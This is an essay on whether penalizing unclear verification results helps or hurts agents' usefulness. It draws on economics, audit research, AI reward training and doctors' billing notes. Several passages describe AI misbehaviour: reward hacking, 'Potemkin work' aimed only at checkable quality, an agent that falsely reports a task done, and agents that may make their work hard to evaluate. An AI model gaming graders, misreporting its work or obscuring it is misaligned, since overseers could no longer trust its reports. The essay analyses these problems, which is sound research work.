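# Working for the Verifier: Does Penalizing Unclear Verification Make Agents Less Useful?

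## What a verifier is, and what it means to penalize an unclear result

A verifier judges work for someone who did not see it done. Auditors, courts and exam markers are verifiers, and so are software tests and language models that grade the output of other language models. Economists call whoever wants the work done the principal and whoever does it the agent. The agent can be a person, a bank or an AI system. Problems arise when the verifier sees only part of what the agent did.

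Suppose a nurse works a night shift at a hospital, and a ward manager comes in at seven and reads the chart. The hospital is the principal, the nurse is the agent, and the manager is the verifier. The chart has times, doses, blood pressures and initials, but not the half hour the nurse spent calming a confused man who kept trying to climb out of bed, unless the nurse stopped to write that down. The real value of the night's work is what it was worth to the hospital and its patients, whether or not it was recorded, but the manager can judge it only from the chart.

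### Good, bad and unclear

The manager's check can end in three ways. The chart may show that every patient got the right dose on time, it may show that one of them got a double dose, or the line for the four o'clock observations may be blank. A nurse who took the readings but ran to an emergency before writing them down leaves the same blank as a nurse who slept through the round. The result is an unclear verdict, which means the check doesn't show whether the work was good or bad.

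The US government has a category for unclear verdicts when it reviews its payments. In its guidance to federal agencies, OMB (2021), the White House Office of Management and Budget, sorts every payment into proper, improper or unknown, where "unknown" means that the agency cannot tell whether the payment was proper. Unknown payments are reported separately, but OMB adds them to the improper ones when it tests whether a program complies with the law. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, put improper payments for fiscal year 2025 at about $186 billion, of which $14.3 billion, or 8 percent, were unknown. In its *Guide to Improper Payments*, FEMA, the federal disaster agency, tells grant recipients that a payment with too little documentation counts as an error, and that they may have to return payments finally found improper.

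Rules like these penalize unclear verification. A rule that doesn't cover unclear results in effect accepts them, because the nurse who leaves the line blank is treated the same as one who records a clean reading.

Another $8.4 billion in the GAO figures was "technically improper," meaning the right sum went to the right recipient but someone skipped a legally required step, such as obtaining a signature. This differs from an unclear verdict because the verifier knows the money went where it should. OMB asks agencies to consider whether the skipped step was needed at all.

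Graders of AI systems face the same choice. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) sorts the checks that coding agents run on their own work into those that support a pass, those that expose an error, and those with no effective result. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader called Sauron that judges an agent's work against a list of criteria, labeling each one met or unmet. If Sauron's budget for investigating runs out, any criterion still undecided counts as unmet. An agent can therefore lose marks because the grader ran out of budget, as well as because its own work was unclear.

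Zhu and Chang (2026), in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, object to scoring every task as either a success or a failure. Sometimes the situation that a test needs never arises. They argue that scoring this as a failure confuses a lack of evidence with a lack of ability, and that scoring it as a success is worse. Their checker, which looks for faults in a simulated agent that acts under changing demand and inventory, can return no verdict. It did so at the first stage for 17 of the 72 units it had to assess, because the agent had not exercised them often enough. Similarly, if no patient deteriorates during a night shift, the chart is no evidence of how the nurse handles an emergency.

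Even a "good" verdict can be weaker than it looks. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that many checks are one-sided. Failing one is solid evidence that the work is wrong, while passing means only that the check found none of the errors it looks for. Software tests are one-sided, and so is the chart. A complete chart rules out missed doses but doesn't show that the care was good. A fair share of the results that verifiers record as good are therefore really unclear.

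### The case for a penalty, and the worry about it

If blank entries aren't penalized, a nurse who missed the four o'clock round does better to leave the line empty than to write "missed". Bad work then becomes concentrated where the verifier can't check it. The nurse is also the one who can easily prevent the problem, because an entry takes ten seconds and the manager can't work out later what happened that night.

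In an AI version from Sanayei and colleagues, a user asked an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replied that the report was done. The saved report put Amazon spending at $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved came to $1,832.48. A grader that accepted the reply without checking the report would have passed the work. If developers use those grades to train the model, they reward convincing false reports of success.

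Now suppose the nurse is penalized for leaving the blank. The nurse can avoid the penalty by doing the round, which is the point of the rule. But the nurse can also shift effort from work that is hard to check to work that has a box on the chart, which is called displacement, or put the effort into the chart itself. A performative record is one made mainly to satisfy a verifier that adds little for the people who must use it. Defensive charting, where clinicians write mainly to protect themselves against a lawsuit or complaint, is a medical example. Either way, the nurse has less time for other work, quite possibly for the care of the confused man. How much less depends on the size of the penalty and how closely the check tracks real value, and a simple model can make this exact.

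Officials who write such rules know about this problem. OMB identifies a significant risk that agencies will invest in controls that damage the programs they protect, and says it wants agencies to spend less time on "low-value activities".

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, raises this worry about AI in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. It expects systems motivated to score well to produce "Potemkin work", meaning that they "only try to do well in ways that are easily verified". It expects this to harm safety research and strategy, where quality is hard to check, more than work on making models more capable, where experiments give quick feedback. The essay is openly speculative and concedes that the same pattern could have more ordinary causes. A model may never have received useful feedback on hard-to-check work, or may not try very hard at it. If missing feedback is the cause,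 softening a penalty would not supply it.

### Goodhart, Scott and Power

The worry is much older than AI. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of research practice, traces it to her 1997 article on audit in British universities. Goodhart's law is about measurements that already exist, whereas a penalty on unclear verdicts adds pressure to produce measurements where there would otherwise have been none.

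That second kind of pressure is closer to what the political scientist James Scott describes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott argues that for most of history, officials knew little about their subjects' wealth, land or even identity, and that states made society "legible" by introducing permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers. He uses the beehive as an example. In old straw hives, the combs followed a different pattern in every colony, and taking the honey often meant destroying the bees. The modern hive was redesigned with frames that lift out and a barrier that keeps the queen away from the honey, so a keeper with no better eyesight than before can inspect the colony and weigh what it produces.

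Scott adds in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) that local naming customs are already precise for people who know the place, whereas official names exist to guide a "stranger". Legibility therefore depends on the reader. It is how easily a given verifier can tell whether a piece of work is good. An outside auditor may learn nothing from the note "Usual trouble in bed six", even if the day nurse understands it completely.

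Legibility also varies within a single piece of work. *One note in three* (2026) examines clinical notes drafted by AI scribes, software that turns a consultation into a medical note. A verification panel reviewed suspected errors and confirmed 37 of 115 suspected wrong doses or measurements, about 32 percent. It confirmed faults that call for judgment, such as an important omission, at a fifth to a seventh of that rate. Suspicions of those faults may have been mistaken more often, but a wrong dose is also easier to confirm because anyone can look it up in the transcript. A verifier who demands firm proof will therefore end up with a list that overrepresents numerical errors.

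Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, studied the same process inside organizations. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) argues that the growth of auditing led organizations to formalize their performance so that it could be audited, and that audits often harm the organizations they examine by imposing their own values. The LSE summary of this research describes quantitative measures introduced to make organizations "inspectable". *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) takes a less bleak view. It argues that keeping an audit trail shapes people's habits, so that they go on producing auditable accounts, but that auditing can add value as well as subvert it. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) uses that model to answer critics of the original book.

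### Four kinds of conduct that look alike

People who complain that someone is "working for the auditor" may mean any of several behaviors, only some of which are dishonest.

A nurse who writes down a blood pressure without taking it is lying, and a better check could in principle catch the false entry.

Suppose instead that the charting software marks a round complete as soon as someone opens each patient's page, and the nurse opens them all at midnight. The nurse has exploited a loophole without making a false statement on the chart. This is the core of what AI researchers call reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the scoring itself from gaps in the environment around it, but describes the boundary between them as fuzzy. The boundary between reward hacking and ingenuity is also fuzzy. Google DeepMind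 (2020) puts unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from the celebrated Move 37 of its Go program AlphaGo to a system that flipped a Lego block over when its designers wanted the block stacked.

Another nurse takes extra readings from stable patients and records them truthfully while the confused man waits. This is honest easy work, and it may be the most important of the four for the question of usefulness, because there is no lie to expose or loophole to close. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, also classifies neglect of unmeasured quality as reward hacking, but warns against pooling it with the other mechanisms into a single rate. The warning is sound whatever the label, because the mechanisms need very different remedies.

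Finally, a nurse may note overnight that a patient's breathing slowed after a new painkiller, so the day doctor halves the dose. The manager can check that entry, and it also helps the patient. Clear documentation like this is part of doing the work well. A rough way to tell it from a performative record is to ask whether anyone would miss the entry if no verifier ever read it.

### How developers train a language model on rewards

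A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, according to probabilities that depend on billions of internal numbers. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model attempt a task many times. A scorer gives each attempt a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over many tasks. The developer is the principal, the model is the agent, and the scorer is the verifier. The developer's intentions reach the model only through the score. When a verdict is unclear, the developer still has to choose a reward for the attempt, which may be a penalty, or leave the attempt out of training.

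The scorer may be a second model trained to imitate human preferences, or an ordinary program that compares an answer with the known one or runs tests on code. Developers prefer a program where they can use one, because it returns the same score every time, almost instantly and almost for free. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, also notes that a program cannot be flattered. The book advises making a task checkable if at all possible, and says that most of its own tasks were chosen partly for that reason. Open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked by a program. Even where a program can do the scoring, the reward usually captures only a narrow notion of quality, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

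In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei turns this preference into a maxim. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Five properties make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them. A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, while a new diet is easy to propose but takes years to test. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and to be much stronger at verifiable tasks than at others.

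The law describes which tasks training works on, and these aren't necessarily the most valuable tasks. A developer who picks tasks because a program can score them makes the nurse's choice on a larger scale, before the model has done anything.

Whether a task can be checked may change as models improve. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task in which models had to reproduce an experiment. Nearly every attempt failed until GPT-5 when judged simply as right or wrong, but models had been improving since GPT-3.5 when judged by how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Much of what looked uncheckable could be graded once the attempts were good enough to tell apart. A program's verdict can also mislead without anyone noticing. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive conditions under which reward rises during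 training while correctness falls. They also show that what developers can observe during such training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. They propose auditing some answers for true correctness and feeding the results back into training.

There are reasonable arguments both that penalizing unclear results makes agents more useful and that it makes them less useful, and which is right depends on the verifier. In medicine, banking, public audit and AI training, the question is whether agents penalized for unclear verdicts do more valuable work or only work that is easier to check. To answer it, we need to know what the verifier checked, what the rule penalized, how the agents' behavior changed, and how the real value of their work changed. The last is the hardest to find out. The verifier's own scores can't measure it, so it has to be measured by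 an outcome that the agents had no reason to make look better than it was.

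## A model of how the penalty changes what an agent does

A penalty for unclear verdicts changes the most profitable way for a nurse to spend a free half hour on a night shift. Suppose the hospital pays by the job. In the morning, the nurse receives whatever value the manager can confirm and loses an amount p if the verdict is unclear. The nurse wants the highest average payoff and has four options.

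Option A is to sit with the confused man. This is worth 10 to the hospital, but the manager can confirm it only half the time. If the nurse sits with him for fifteen minutes and spends the other fifteen writing a full record, the value halves to 5, but the manager can confirm it 90 percent of the time. Option B is to take one more blood pressure reading from a stable patient. This is worth only 1, but the manager can confirm it 98 percent of the time. Option C is to give the man a sedative he doesn't need, which does 20 worth of harm. One time in ten, the manager catches this and fines the nurse 20. Otherwise the chart shows a sleeping patient, the verdict is unclear, and the nurse gains a quiet night worth 8.

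| Option | Real value | Verdict | Nurse's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sit with the man | 10 | good 50%, unclear 50% | 5 − 0.5p |
| A with a full record | 5 | good 90%, unclear 10% | 4.5 − 0.1p |
| B: extra reading | 1 | good 98%, unclear 2% | 0.98 − 0.02p |
| C: needless sedative | −20 | bad 10%, unclear 90% | 5.2 − 0.9p |

With no penalty, the nurse gives the sedative because its payoff, 5.2, is the highest. But the sedative also leads to an unclear verdict most often, so its payoff falls fastest as the penalty p rises. At p = 0.5 it ties with sitting with the man, which is the job the hospital wants, and above that the nurse sits with him. Above p = 1.25 the full record has the highest payoff, so the nurse spends half the time writing. Above p = 44 the extra blood pressure reading has the highest payoff. Above p = 49 even that payoff is negative on average, and a nurse who could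 turn the work down would do so.

As the penalty rises, the hospital gets −20, then 10, then 5, then 1. It does best only when the penalty is between 0.5 and 1.25. In Előd Takáts's model of how banks report suspicious transactions, raising fines past a certain point similarly makes the reports less informative.

A manager who can't locate the best range should err on the high side here, because the hospital loses 5 if the penalty is slightly too large and 30 if it is slightly too small. That advice depends on how bad the shortcut is. If option C were just lazier care worth 6, the hospital would lose only 4 by setting the penalty too low. Without option C, the nurse would sit with the man at p = 0, and a penalty could only make matters worse.

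The penalty separates A from C because an unclear verdict is some evidence of bad work. If equal numbers of nurses chose the two options, 64 percent of the unclear verdicts would come from the sedative (0.9 out of 1.4). If sitting with the man also left an unclear verdict 90 percent of the time, the penalty would lower both payoffs equally and could not change which option the nurse preferred.

### When the record is cheap

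Now suppose a one-line note works as well as the full record. It takes a minute and a half of the thirty, so the care is still worth 9.5, and the manager can confirm it 90 percent of the time. The nurse's average payoff is 8.55 − 0.1p, which is higher than for any other option from p = 0 until p reaches about 95, so the penalty doesn't change the nurse's choice in that range. The nurse no longer prefers the sedative, because the nurse can now get credit for honest work.

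So the effort it takes to write the record matters at least as much as the size of the penalty. A hospital that makes notes quicker to write gets more from this nurse than one that fines blank entries.

The example also shows that the nurse has a reason to keep records even when p = 0, because the nurse receives nothing for an unclear verdict and so forgoes 10 every second time. With no penalty, the nurse prefers the record to every other option once it leaves more than about 5.8 of the original 10 intact. The nurse would therefore write a record that left 6, even though the hospital would get 4 less than from unrecorded care.

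At the other extreme, the hospital could pay based on the nurse's own report whenever it can't check. Su (2026) models this in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* for AI assistants that keep an account, a memory and a stream of tasks over weeks. The agent picks a level of effort that the principal can't see, then reports success or failure. If a bonus depends on a report that nobody verifies, the agent does best by always reporting success. It then gets the bonus whether or not it made an effort, so the bonus gives it no reason to make one.

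The meaning of p is less obvious for an AI system, which has no use for money. During training, developers can subtract it from the reward. After training, Su proposes tying an agent's computing budget, permissions and choice of model to its verified record. Su counts p as a real incentive only if it enters the agent's decision, which a stern sentence in the instructions may not do. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 checkable tasks, persuasive wording had no detectable effect on verified success. A policy that allocated more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. This is evidence that extra computing helps, but much weaker evidence that a model will work harder to earn it. Su also reports that the full scheme cut gaming from 33 to 12 percent, but only in a simulation where the agents' response to incentives was programmed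 in.

### Why weak incentives can be best

The four options are a crude version of a problem that the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They wanted to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage when the theory of the time predicted pay for performance. Earlier models mostly gave the agent one task, but theirs included several, only some of which can be measured.

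In their model the agent divides effort among the tasks, t₁, t₂ and so on, at a personal cost C that depends on all of them together. The principal receives a benefit B, which may be impossible to observe. What the two of them can observe is a measure x, equal to the agent's output plus random noise. The wage is linear in that measure:

w = αx + β

Here β is a fixed sum and α, the strength of the incentive, is the pay for each unit of measured output. Because the agent dislikes risk, a wage that varies with noise is worth ½rα²σ² less to it than the average wage, where r is the agent's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. The fixed sum only divides the gains between the two parties, so the best contract uses the α that maximizes B − C − ½rα²σ², given that the agent will choose whatever effort suits it best under that α.

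Their main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills (task 1) but not higher-order thinking (task 2). Teachers are willing to teach some of both without a bonus. The best bonus for test scores is then

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value of a little more effort on each task. The terms with two subscripts describe how effort on one task changes the cost of further effort on the same task or the other one. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of higher-order teaching that a teacher drops for each extra unit of test preparation. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 3 and displaces half an hour of discussion worth 8 an hour. The numerator is then 3 − (0.5 × 8) = −1, so the ideal bonus would be negative. But teachers can always lower a test score without effort, so the best bonus in practice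 is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

When the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative. Effort on the measured task then makes the other one easier, so the bonus should be larger than it would be for the measured task alone. For example, a nurse who writes down every reading may find it easier to notice that a patient is getting worse, in which case rewarding complete charts also improves care.

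Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result concerns a builder remodeling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and doesn't care how they are divided. On a fixed wage, the builder is happy to divide them as the homeowner wishes. But even a small bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put every hour into punctuality, which makes the job worthless. A fixed wage is therefore the best linear contract, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This result depends on the assumption that the builder has no preference between tasks. If the builder took a little pride in careful work, a small bonus would do only a little damage, as in the formula for teachers.

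Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, reached a related conclusion about contracts that base pay on something other than the principal's objective. These contracts generally fall short of the ideal even when the agent is indifferent to risk, and the size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

Both theories cover noisy or incomplete measures, but not unclear verdicts. A penalty for unclear verdicts works much like a larger α, because it widens the gap in pay between work the verifier can see and work it can't. It also adds risk, which didn't matter to the nurse in the example, who cared only about the average. If the nurse instead slightly dislikes risk, modeled by subtracting Holmstrom and Milgrom's charge with r = 0.02, the sedative is less attractive than sitting with the man even at p = 0, because its fine is rare but heavy.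 The nurse also switches to the full record at a penalty of about 0.6 instead of 1.25. These figures are rough, because the charge is exact only for normally distributed pay. The penalty has no useful range for this nurse, because the fine for proven misconduct is already enough to deter the sedative.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose remedies other than weak incentives. The principal can remove the competing temptation, as when an employer forbids private business in working hours. In the example, a hospital that locked the drug cupboard would get the full 10 with no penalty. Or the principal can split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. One nurse would do the rounds and be held responsible for every blank on the chart, while a colleague sat with the patients. In their model, it is best to make the two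 jobs differ as much as possible in how easily they can be measured, but the model leaves out what is lost when the nurse who takes the readings no longer knows the patient.

They cite fast food as evidence. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King pay at most 10 percent of sales in royalties, which leaves them with very strong incentives, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically have no performance pay. They argue that the franchisee owns the long-term value of the business and so won't neglect it, whereas a manager on commission might. They also cite research on electronics firms, where difficulty in measuring each salesperson's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales force. Both patterns fit the theory, but they come from comparing existing contracts rather than from experiments that changed an incentive.

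### The same argument applied to AI

AI researchers have since taken up the idea. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with using the principal-agent framework in 2020 to study AI systems whose reward leaves out part of what people want. Wang and Huang, in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), make the stronger claim that any AI agent trained against a limited evaluation will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation misses, regardless of the training method.

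The model starts from five axioms. The quality of a piece of work has several dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and honesty. The evaluation captures only some of these dimensions. The agent responds to the evaluation, since otherwise training would be pointless. The agent's effort is limited. When an agent has several tools, such as a search engine and a code editor, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so do many pairs of tools.

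Each dimension has a true weight w, its importance to the principal. Each dimension that the evaluation covers also has a reward weight r. The agent acts on a mixture of the two, set by a number λ between 0 and 1 that Wang and Huang call the alignment gap. Its effective weight is λr + (1 − λ)w for a dimension the evaluation covers and (1 − λ)w for one it misses. At λ = 0 the agent gives every dimension the same weight as the principal does, and as λ approaches 1 it acts only on the reward weights.

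The paper derives Proposition 1 from this. Compared with an ideal agent that has the same budget and uses the true weights, the real agent puts less effort into every unseen dimension, except those the ideal agent would also ignore, and the total value of its work is lower. This is because unseen dimensions have the lowest ratio of effective to true weight, so an agent dividing a fixed budget shifts effort away from them.

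Wang and Huang call that ratio the distortion index and present it as a practical tool. A developer can ask experts to estimate w and can often compute r directly from a reward model, which is harder to do for a human manager's preferences. According to their Corollary 1, if effort turns into quality in the same way on every dimension, the agent will put too much effort into a dimension whose index is above 1 and too little into one whose index is below 1. They use this to explain why models flatter users. If raters reward pleasing answers by more than the answers are worth, the index for pleasing people is above 1.

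### Testing the result with numbers

A small example shows that the corollary is wrong as stated. Suppose there are three dimensions, each with a true weight of 1, a budget of 3 units of effort, and λ = 0.5. The quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal agent spends 1 unit on each. Now suppose the evaluation covers the first two dimensions, with reward weights of 1.2 and 5, and misses the third.

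The effective weights are 1.1, 3 and 0.5. Since the true weights are all 1, these are also the distortion indices. With square-root returns, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, which gives about 0.35, 2.58 and 0.07 units. The third dimension gets far too little effort, as Proposition 1 predicts. The corollary predicts too much effort on the first dimension, because its index is 1.1, but the agent spends only about a third of what it should there.

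The mistake is in how the corollary treats the effort budget. The second dimension is so well rewarded that it draws effort away from everything else, including a dimension that is slightly over-rewarded. A dimension gains effort only if its index is high enough relative to the agent's other opportunities, which in this example means above 1.87. A dimension with an index below 1 can also gain effort. With reward weights of 0.8 on both visible dimensions, each has an index of 0.9 but gets 1.3 units instead of 1. Another part of the corollary, that a higher index means more effort, fails when the true weights differ. If λ is 0.5, an unseen dimension with a true weight of 4 gets more effort than a visible one with a true weight and reward weight of 1, although the unseen dimension's index is half as large.

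*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a distortion index based on Wang and Huang's theory, but it computes the index from test coverage alone, leaving out the reward weights. A dimension with no tests scores 1, and the best-covered dimension scores 0. If the tests in the example covered the first two dimensions equally, the library would correctly flag the third but report no distortion in the first. Anyone using the index to decide where to look for trouble would miss the neglect of visible work, because it results from the relative rewards, which coverage doesn't measure.

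Proposition 1 holds in the example, where the agent's work is worth 2.46 against an ideal of 3. But the proposition compares the agent with an ideal agent, and a principal deciding whether to check needs a comparison with an unchecked one. In Wang and Huang's model the two are the same, because an agent that ignores its evaluation spends its whole budget on the principal's own goals. The model therefore excludes idleness and the needless sedative. If an unchecked agent instead divided its effort perfectly but used less than about two-thirds of its budget, its work would be worth less than the distorted agent's. The proof shows that limited checking causes some loss relative to the ideal, but not whether that loss exceeds the benefit of checking.

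The result also depends on what it means for an evaluation to "cover" a dimension. Wang and Huang consider the objection that one reward model could judge an agent's whole performance at once. They reply that a single score is one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the model, and so leaves nearly everything else uncontrolled. But an agent that maximized a single score would behave ideally if that score equaled the principal's true valuation. The distortion comes from what a score omits or misweights and has little to do with the number of scores.

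Wang and Huang's argument about tools has a similar gap. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so a testing budget that grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools will eventually cover almost none of the interactions. They conclude that distortion grows with the number of tools. But this counts interactions without weighing them by importance, and a few well-chosen tests may cover most of what the principal cares about. The conclusion also requires that lower coverage always means more distortion, which Proposition 1 doesn't establish. They do suggest a good experiment, giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the quality of the work that nobody evaluates.

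They conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start spending effort to make its work hard to evaluate, though they say their proof is incomplete. If they are right, the case for penalizing unclear verdicts is stronger. An agent gains from obscurity only if an unclear verdict is better for it than a clear one, and a penalty can remove that advantage.

### Checking less as trust grows

So far the manager has judged a single night. Over many nights, a manager can learn whom to trust and check less, which also reduces the number of records anyone has to write just for checking.

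Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as this reduction in checking. They simulate a population of players who meet repeatedly and copy whichever strategies do well. A trusting player gives up a little of its payoff to check its partner every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by enough. It then checks only occasionally, but returns to checking every round if it finds a defection. Trust increased cooperation most where cheating was most tempting. It also helped when players sometimes made mistakes, because a mistake in an unchecked round did no lasting damage, whereas a player who checks every round and always retaliates can turn one mistake into a long run of mutual retaliation.

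The obvious weakness is an agent who behaves well until the checks stop. Perret and colleagues include such a strategy, and *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (Ablyatifov and Lukyanov, 2025) models a case where it can work indefinitely. An administrator repeatedly advances money to an agency, which is either honest or willing to steal the money when it can get away with it. The administrator refuses agencies with poor reputations and audits those with middling ones. The first audit either exposes the agency or raises its reputation to a threshold where the administrator begins to alternate between audited and unaudited grants. The agency knows which grants are audited, so a dishonest one delivers every audited project, steals every unaudited grant, and can collect clean findings forever. Those findings are accurate, but the administrator can no longer learn from them whether the agency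 is honest.

The audits are still worth having, because they make dishonest agencies deliver the projects that are subject to audit. But making audits cheaper can reduce the share of potential spending that ends up in real projects. Suppose a project is worth 10 and costs 6 to fund, an audit program costs 1 and inspects half the projects, next year's payoffs count for 90 percent of this year's, and the agency has a 60 percent chance of being honest. If the cost of auditing falls to 0.5, the administrator wants to be 95 percent sure the agency is honest before relaxing the audits, instead of 90 percent. About 8 percent of dishonest agencies then survive the first inspection, down from 17 percent. In the long run, the share of potential spending that ends up in real projects falls from 65 to 62 percent, because even dishonest agencies delivered something while they had funding. The administrator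 is still better off, because less money goes to audits and theft, so the number of finished projects is a misleading measure of whether the reform worked.

Too much checking can also damage trust. Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, study an agent who must keep making an effort to remain eligible for resources. They find that effort and later oversight are substitutes when trust is high, and the principal inspects at random. When trust is low, effort and oversight reinforce each other, which can create a coordination problem. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov note that related work also finds that more frequent inspections shorten the periods of trust that good work earns, and can leave the agent with no reason to invest in quality.

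The logic of relaxing is clearest in *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026), where an immigration authority employs a visa officer on a fixed wage. The officer should make the effort to study each application before deciding, and the authority can pay to verify that this happened. An officer with no preference about the outcome will do the work if the chance of a check, multiplied by the present value of keeping the job, is at least the value of avoiding the effort. If avoiding the effort is worth 1 and keeping the job is worth 10, the authority must check one case in ten. If the job is worth 20, one in twenty is enough. The authority can therefore save on checks by making the job more attractive, which it does in this model by promising a lighter workload to officers who have passed enough checks. The promise makes checks rarer in every period before the reward arrives. Ahmadzadeh proves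 that these savings always justify some reward of this kind, however cheap the checks are.

The same condition matters for AI agents because a system that keeps no identity or memory from one task to the next has no job to lose. The threat of later dismissal therefore can't replace checking its work now. Su argues formally that a principal can sustain high effort through such threats only if the agent persists.

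These models differ on how an unclear result should affect an agent's standing. In Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's model, an inconclusive inspection does not harm the arrangement if it is equally likely for honest and dishonest agencies and for good and bad conduct. Such a result carries no information, so the administrator's opinion should not change, and the only effect is that conclusive inspections become rarer. False accusations do more damage because they can destroy the link between good conduct and continued funding.

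Ahmadzadeh reaches a harsher conclusion for an officer with a strong bias. Suppose the officer likes approving visas, and the average benefit from honest approvals outweighs the effort of studying the files. Under the authority's best policy, every refusal improves the officer's standing and every unverified approval worsens it. After enough unverified approvals, the authority is certain to fire the officer, even if every one of them was correct. When the bias is weaker and idleness is the main concern, unverified decisions can leave the officer's standing unchanged.

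The authority in this model knows that the officer has done nothing wrong but fires the officer anyway, because the threat reduces the number of checks it has to pay for. That is a real argument for penalizing unclear results, but the model omits the main drawback, which is that the penalty can draw effort away from the work. The officer in the model can't choose easier applications or spend time padding the files.

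## Doctors' notes written to satisfy billing rules

Between 1995 and 2021, American doctors had a financial reason to pad their notes, because the price of a visit depended partly on how many items the doctor had written down. Here the doctor is the agent, and the verifier is a claims reviewer who has only the note to go on. The insurer wants proof of what happened, while the patient mostly wants the next doctor to be able to find what matters.

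### What the rules counted

Each visit had a billing level, and higher levels paid more. For most visits, the level depended on the history the doctor took, the physical examination, and the difficulty of the medical decisions. Under the *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services*, the fullest history required at least four details of the present illness, such as its location and severity. It also required a review of at least ten body systems and items from the patient's past, family or social history. A full general examination required findings on at least 8 of 12 organ systems.

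The *1997 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* made the count more exact by giving each part of the examination a bullet point. Looking at the lips, teeth and gums was one bullet. One to five bullets qualified as the lowest level of examination, six were enough for the second level, and twelve were enough for the third. The top level required at least two bullets in each of nine areas. In 2005, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, told reviewers on its web page *Documentation Guidelines for E&M Services* to use whichever set of rules favored the doctor.

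The 1997 rules required "performance and documentation" of each item, so an examination that a doctor carried out but didn't record earned nothing. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy* (2022), by the neurologists Rodríguez-Fernández, Loeb and Hier, repeats a maxim that doctors learn in training: "If it wasn't documented, it wasn't done". An unclear verdict therefore counted as a bad one, and the penalty was the difference in price between two billing levels.

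### From a count to a template

Suppose a doctor examines nine organ systems in a new patient but writes down findings on only five. The reviewer can confirm only those five, so the doctor may be paid for a smaller examination than the one performed. The obvious response is to write down all nine. Normal findings were the easiest to add, because the rules accepted "normal" or "negative" for a healthy organ but did not accept "abnormal" without a description.

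Electronic records made it even easier to write notes that satisfy billing rules. A template can insert normal findings for every body system with one click, and the doctor then changes the ones that were abnormal. If the doctor changes nothing, the note records a complete examination with normal results. Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues warn that such templates can record parts of a neurological examination as normal when nobody tested them. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because untested findings stay in the note unless the doctor makes the effort to delete them.

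At the next visit, the doctor can copy the whole note and edit it. The rules allowed a doctor to cite an earlier history by date and location and record only what had changed, but copying takes less thought and leaves a reviewer less to question.

By this stage the count has lost much of its value as evidence. Doctors who examined nine systems and doctors who examined two can produce the same page, and the reviewer can't tell them apart. The easily made record helped the night nurse's hospital on the assumption that it was true and that nobody lost time reading it.

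### What happened to the notes

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.7 million notes from office visits at Oregon Health & Science University between 2009 and 2018. The median note grew 60 percent over that period, from 401 words to 642. The study also compared about a million of the notes with the same author's previous note on the same patient. The median share of words repeated in exactly the same order rose from 48 to 59 percent.

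Software logs also recorded where the text came from. In the average note in 2018, staff had typed 29 percent of the text and copied 15 percent, and templates had supplied the other 56 percent. An earlier study of hospital notes, by Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017), found even less typing. In its more than 26,000 notes, doctors had typed 18 percent of the text, copied 46 percent and imported 35 percent from other parts of the record, according to Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues. Hospital doctors write about the same patient every day, which probably explains much of the extra copying.

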